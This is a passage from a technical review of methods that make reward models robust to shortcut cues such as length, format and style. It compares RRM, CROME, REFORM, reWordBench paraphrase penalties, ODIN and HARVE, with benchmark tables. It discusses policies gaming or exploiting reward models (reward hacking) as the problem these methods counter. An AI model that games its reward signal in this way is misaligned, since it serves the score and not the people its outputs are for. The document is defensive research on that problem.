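Developers do not always know which shortcuts a reward model will learn. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) address this in *RRM* by borrowing responses from other prompts. For each comparison, they draw two other comparisons at random and make 14 new pairs for the original prompt. Eight of these pair one of the prompt's own two responses with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own response is labeled the winner. The other six pair two borrowed responses and are labeled ties. A borrowed response keeps its length, formatting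 and stock phrases but no longer answers the question, so those cues stop predicting the winner.

They started with 700,000 comparisons. They then took a random half of the new pairs and kept only those on which the ordinary reward model's predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. Adding these to the original comparisons brought the training set to 2.4 million pairs. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

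| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat-Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

The method improved the Chat-Hard score, as one would expect if it made the model rely less on superficial cues, but it lowered the reasoning score.

Liu and colleagues also used each reward model to rank responses for DPO. With RRM, the policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The uncorrected win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, while responses became 29% shorter. The policy thus mainly learned to give answers of similar quality in fewer words. Quality improved more clearly with best-of-64 sampling, where the uncorrected win rate rose from 57.6% to 63.0%.

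The ties added little. Without them, the DPO policy's length-corrected win rate was still 51.7%, and its score on another benchmark was slightly higher. This is probably because the other borrowed pairs already have much of the same effect. The prompt's preferred and rejected responses are each paired with the same four borrowed ones, so before filtering, the winning responses aren't longer on average than the losing ones.

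A flexible model could also satisfy the ties between off-topic responses by giving them all the same low score, while still favouring length among relevant responses. The shorter answers suggest that this did not fully happen.

CROME, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), also teaches the reward model what should affect the score. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites a response to make it better or worse in one of them, which gives a new pair with a known winner. The method then places the new and original pairs under unrelated prompts and labels them as ties. If an improved answer is also longer, for example, the new pair could teach the model to favour length, and the tie counteracts that.

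Srivastava and colleagues trained all the methods on UltraFeedback. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy for Bradley-Terry reward models.

| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Srivastava and colleagues also trained models that take both responses as input together, which makes six comparisons in all. CROME beat RRM on safety by 6 to 12 points in all six, but did worse on Chat-Hard in three. Some of its lead may therefore come from Gemini's knowledge of what is harmful. When they replaced Gemini with a smaller open model, CROME's lead over RRM in one setting fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points. They see the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the larger model's knowledge.

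Ties mattered more in CROME than in RRM, since every version of CROME with ties was more robust than the version without them. In best-of-32 sampling, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice on 45% of prompts and RRM's on 22%, with no difference on the rest. Srivastava and colleagues did not train a policy against CROME's scores.

### When a tie is not really a tie

All these methods depend on correctly identifying, whether by a person or by a rule, when two responses are equally good. RRM's rule is that a response written for the prompt always beats one written for another prompt, and that two responses written for other prompts are equally bad. This rule can be wrong. For example, if a prompt asks for something dangerous and the rejected response complies, the rule still ranks that response above a harmless answer to another prompt.

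Rewriting a response can accidentally change its quality, which Srivastava and colleagues give as a reason for preferring ties under unrelated prompts to ties made by paraphrasing. Suppose that, in the example where tied responses differ by one unit in length, the longer response is also half a unit more accurate. The weight on accuracy then falls from 0.52 to 0.45, because the random labels teach the model that accuracy matters less.

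The model that writes the new responses can also introduce a shortcut. If all the improved responses came from Gemini, a reward model could learn to favour Gemini's style, much as Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models learned to favour the style of popular models. CROME reduces this risk because Gemini writes worse versions as well as better ones. *DynaCF* (2026) changes surface cues with simple substitutions and rules instead of free rewriting. This is safer, but it can only change cues that someone has thought of.

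Labelling a pair as a tie can also be a value judgement. For example, labelling a bulleted list and a paragraph as a tie trains the model to ignore a format preference that many people have.

### Training on the reward model's own mistakes

A developer can also search for responses that the current reward model scores wrongly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, propose a method called REFORM that works as follows:

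1. Train one policy on the human preferences and another on the same preferences reversed.
2. Let the first policy write responses, but at each step choose the likely next token that gives the lowest reward. This produces good responses with low scores.
3. Do the opposite with the second policy, to produce bad responses with high scores.
4. Keep the responses that the reward model ranks on the wrong side of the original pair, add them with the correct label, and retrain.

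REFORM applies this to the 5% of comparisons with the lowest loss, which strongly influence what the model learns. On two safety datasets, it added about 10% more pairs, whereas RRM made the same datasets eight times as large. Pathmanathan and Huang then padded, capitalised, repeated or misspelled parts of the test responses. On average, REFORM lost less accuracy than ordinary training or RRM, but this was not true for capitalisation.

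REFORM's accuracy on unchanged responses was 62.7% on one dataset and 67.0% on the other, compared with 63.3% and 68.8% for ordinary training. With 512 test pairs per dataset, these differences are within sampling error. Policies trained against REFORM's scores with PPO and DPO wrote somewhat less harmful responses, as judged by Gemini.

This search addresses the main weakness of fixed environments because it produces the kind of response a policy might find when optimising the score. But one round finds only the first reward model's mistakes, and the retrained model may have new ones. The labels are also correct only if the first policy's responses are good and the second's are bad, and the search can make this less likely by pushing both towards unusual text. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also trains on responses that fool the reward model and reports better policies after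 reinforcement learning.

### Direct comparisons

The cleanest comparison between changing the data and changing the objective uses the same paraphrases for both. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built *reWordBench* by altering RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as adding typos or swapping the format of the final answer. Leading reward models did much worse on the altered items. In mathematics, changing only the answer format lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

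To make reward models more robust, Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every response in a dataset of human ratings. One reward model trained on the paraphrases as extra examples with the same ratings. Another had a penalty on the difference between the score $r$ of a response and the score $\tilde r$ of its paraphrase:

$$(r-s)^2+10\,(r-\tilde r)^2,$$

where $s$ is the human rating. The two approaches are more alike than they look, because the loss with extra examples is

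$$(r-s)^2+(\tilde r-s)^2=2\Big(\frac{r+\tilde r}{2}-s\Big)^2+\frac12(r-\tilde r)^2.$$

Training on the paraphrases as data thus already includes a consistency penalty, but a much weaker one.

| Part of RewardBench | Original: ordinary | Original: extra data | Original: penalty | Altered: ordinary | Altered: extra data | Altered: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
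| Chat-Hard | 70.6% | 67.5% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 79.8% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 67.0% | 69.1% |

The penalty beat the extra data on altered items in all four parts, by 0.5 to 3.1 points. It also helped with alterations very different from paraphrasing. But compared with ordinary training, it lowered accuracy on the original items by 2 to 6 points, and on safety it did worse even on the altered items. In best-of-64 sampling and in fine-tuning on the selected responses, a language-model judge preferred the penalised model's results to the ordinary model's in up to 59% of cases.

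Liu and colleagues compared RRM with ODIN, which changes the objective to separate a response's quality score from its length. ODIN's policy had a length-corrected win rate of 48.3%, which is over three quarters of RRM's gain over ordinary training, using only the original comparisons. Without the length correction, RRM's win rate was higher than ordinary training's, but ODIN's was lower, at 37.1%. However, Ye and colleagues' penalty on several cues, which also changes the objective, beat a data-augmentation method in their own tests.

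Comparisons between changes to the preference data and changes to the objective are rare, partly for practical reasons. For example, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) left out Wang and colleagues' MMD penalty as a baseline because the penalty's code was not public.

### Labels, costs and coverage

| | Penalties across environments | Penalties on a named cue | Changes to the data |
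|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | IRM, V-REx | MMD, PRISM | RRM, CROME, tie training, REFORM |
| Extra information | Source of each comparison | Value of the cue for every response | Pairs known to be equal, or to have a clear winner |
| Main cost | Tuning the penalty | Measuring the cue and tuning | Writing and checking pairs; from 10% to 700% more training data |
| Cues covered | Those whose effect differs between environments | Those on the list | Those that vary in the added pairs |
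| Can cover new kinds of response | No | No | Yes, if the added pairs include them |
| Evidence for language reward models | Almost none | Small gains, mostly on inserted cues | Larger gains on benchmarks, and better policies in several studies |

The row on new kinds of response matters most for reinforcement learning. With a penalty, the reward model still learns only from the old comparisons, but a developer can pad some answers heavily and add them to the preference data with the right label. Neither approach helps when preferences differ between groups.

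The evidence for changing the data also has gaps. The largest effects come from the hotel and emoji tasks, where researchers controlled the shortcut. RRM and CROME have results on general benchmarks, but their reward models were trained on several times as much data as the ordinary ones, or on a stronger model's rewrites. A fair test would train a reward model with an invariance penalty on the same pairs.

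The two approaches can also be combined, as Moya and colleagues point out in *Selective Tie Learning*. The simplest way is to give ties more weight in the loss, as Wu and colleagues did with paraphrases. CROME has a setting for this, but Srivastava and colleagues kept it at 1. Developers could also compare environments to find cues whose effects vary, then write ties for those cues. Or they could use group DRO to give more weight to the type of tie the model handles worst.

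Matched pairs can correct a reward model without retraining it. *HARVE* (2026) uses a small set of pairs, each with a good response and one that games the score, to find directions in the model's internal features that are linked to gaming, then removes those directions from the final layer's weights. Across eight reward models, this improved robustness more than fine-tuning did and preserved general performance. Like last-layer retraining on images, it takes little enough compute to repeat whenever a policy learns a new way to raise its score.
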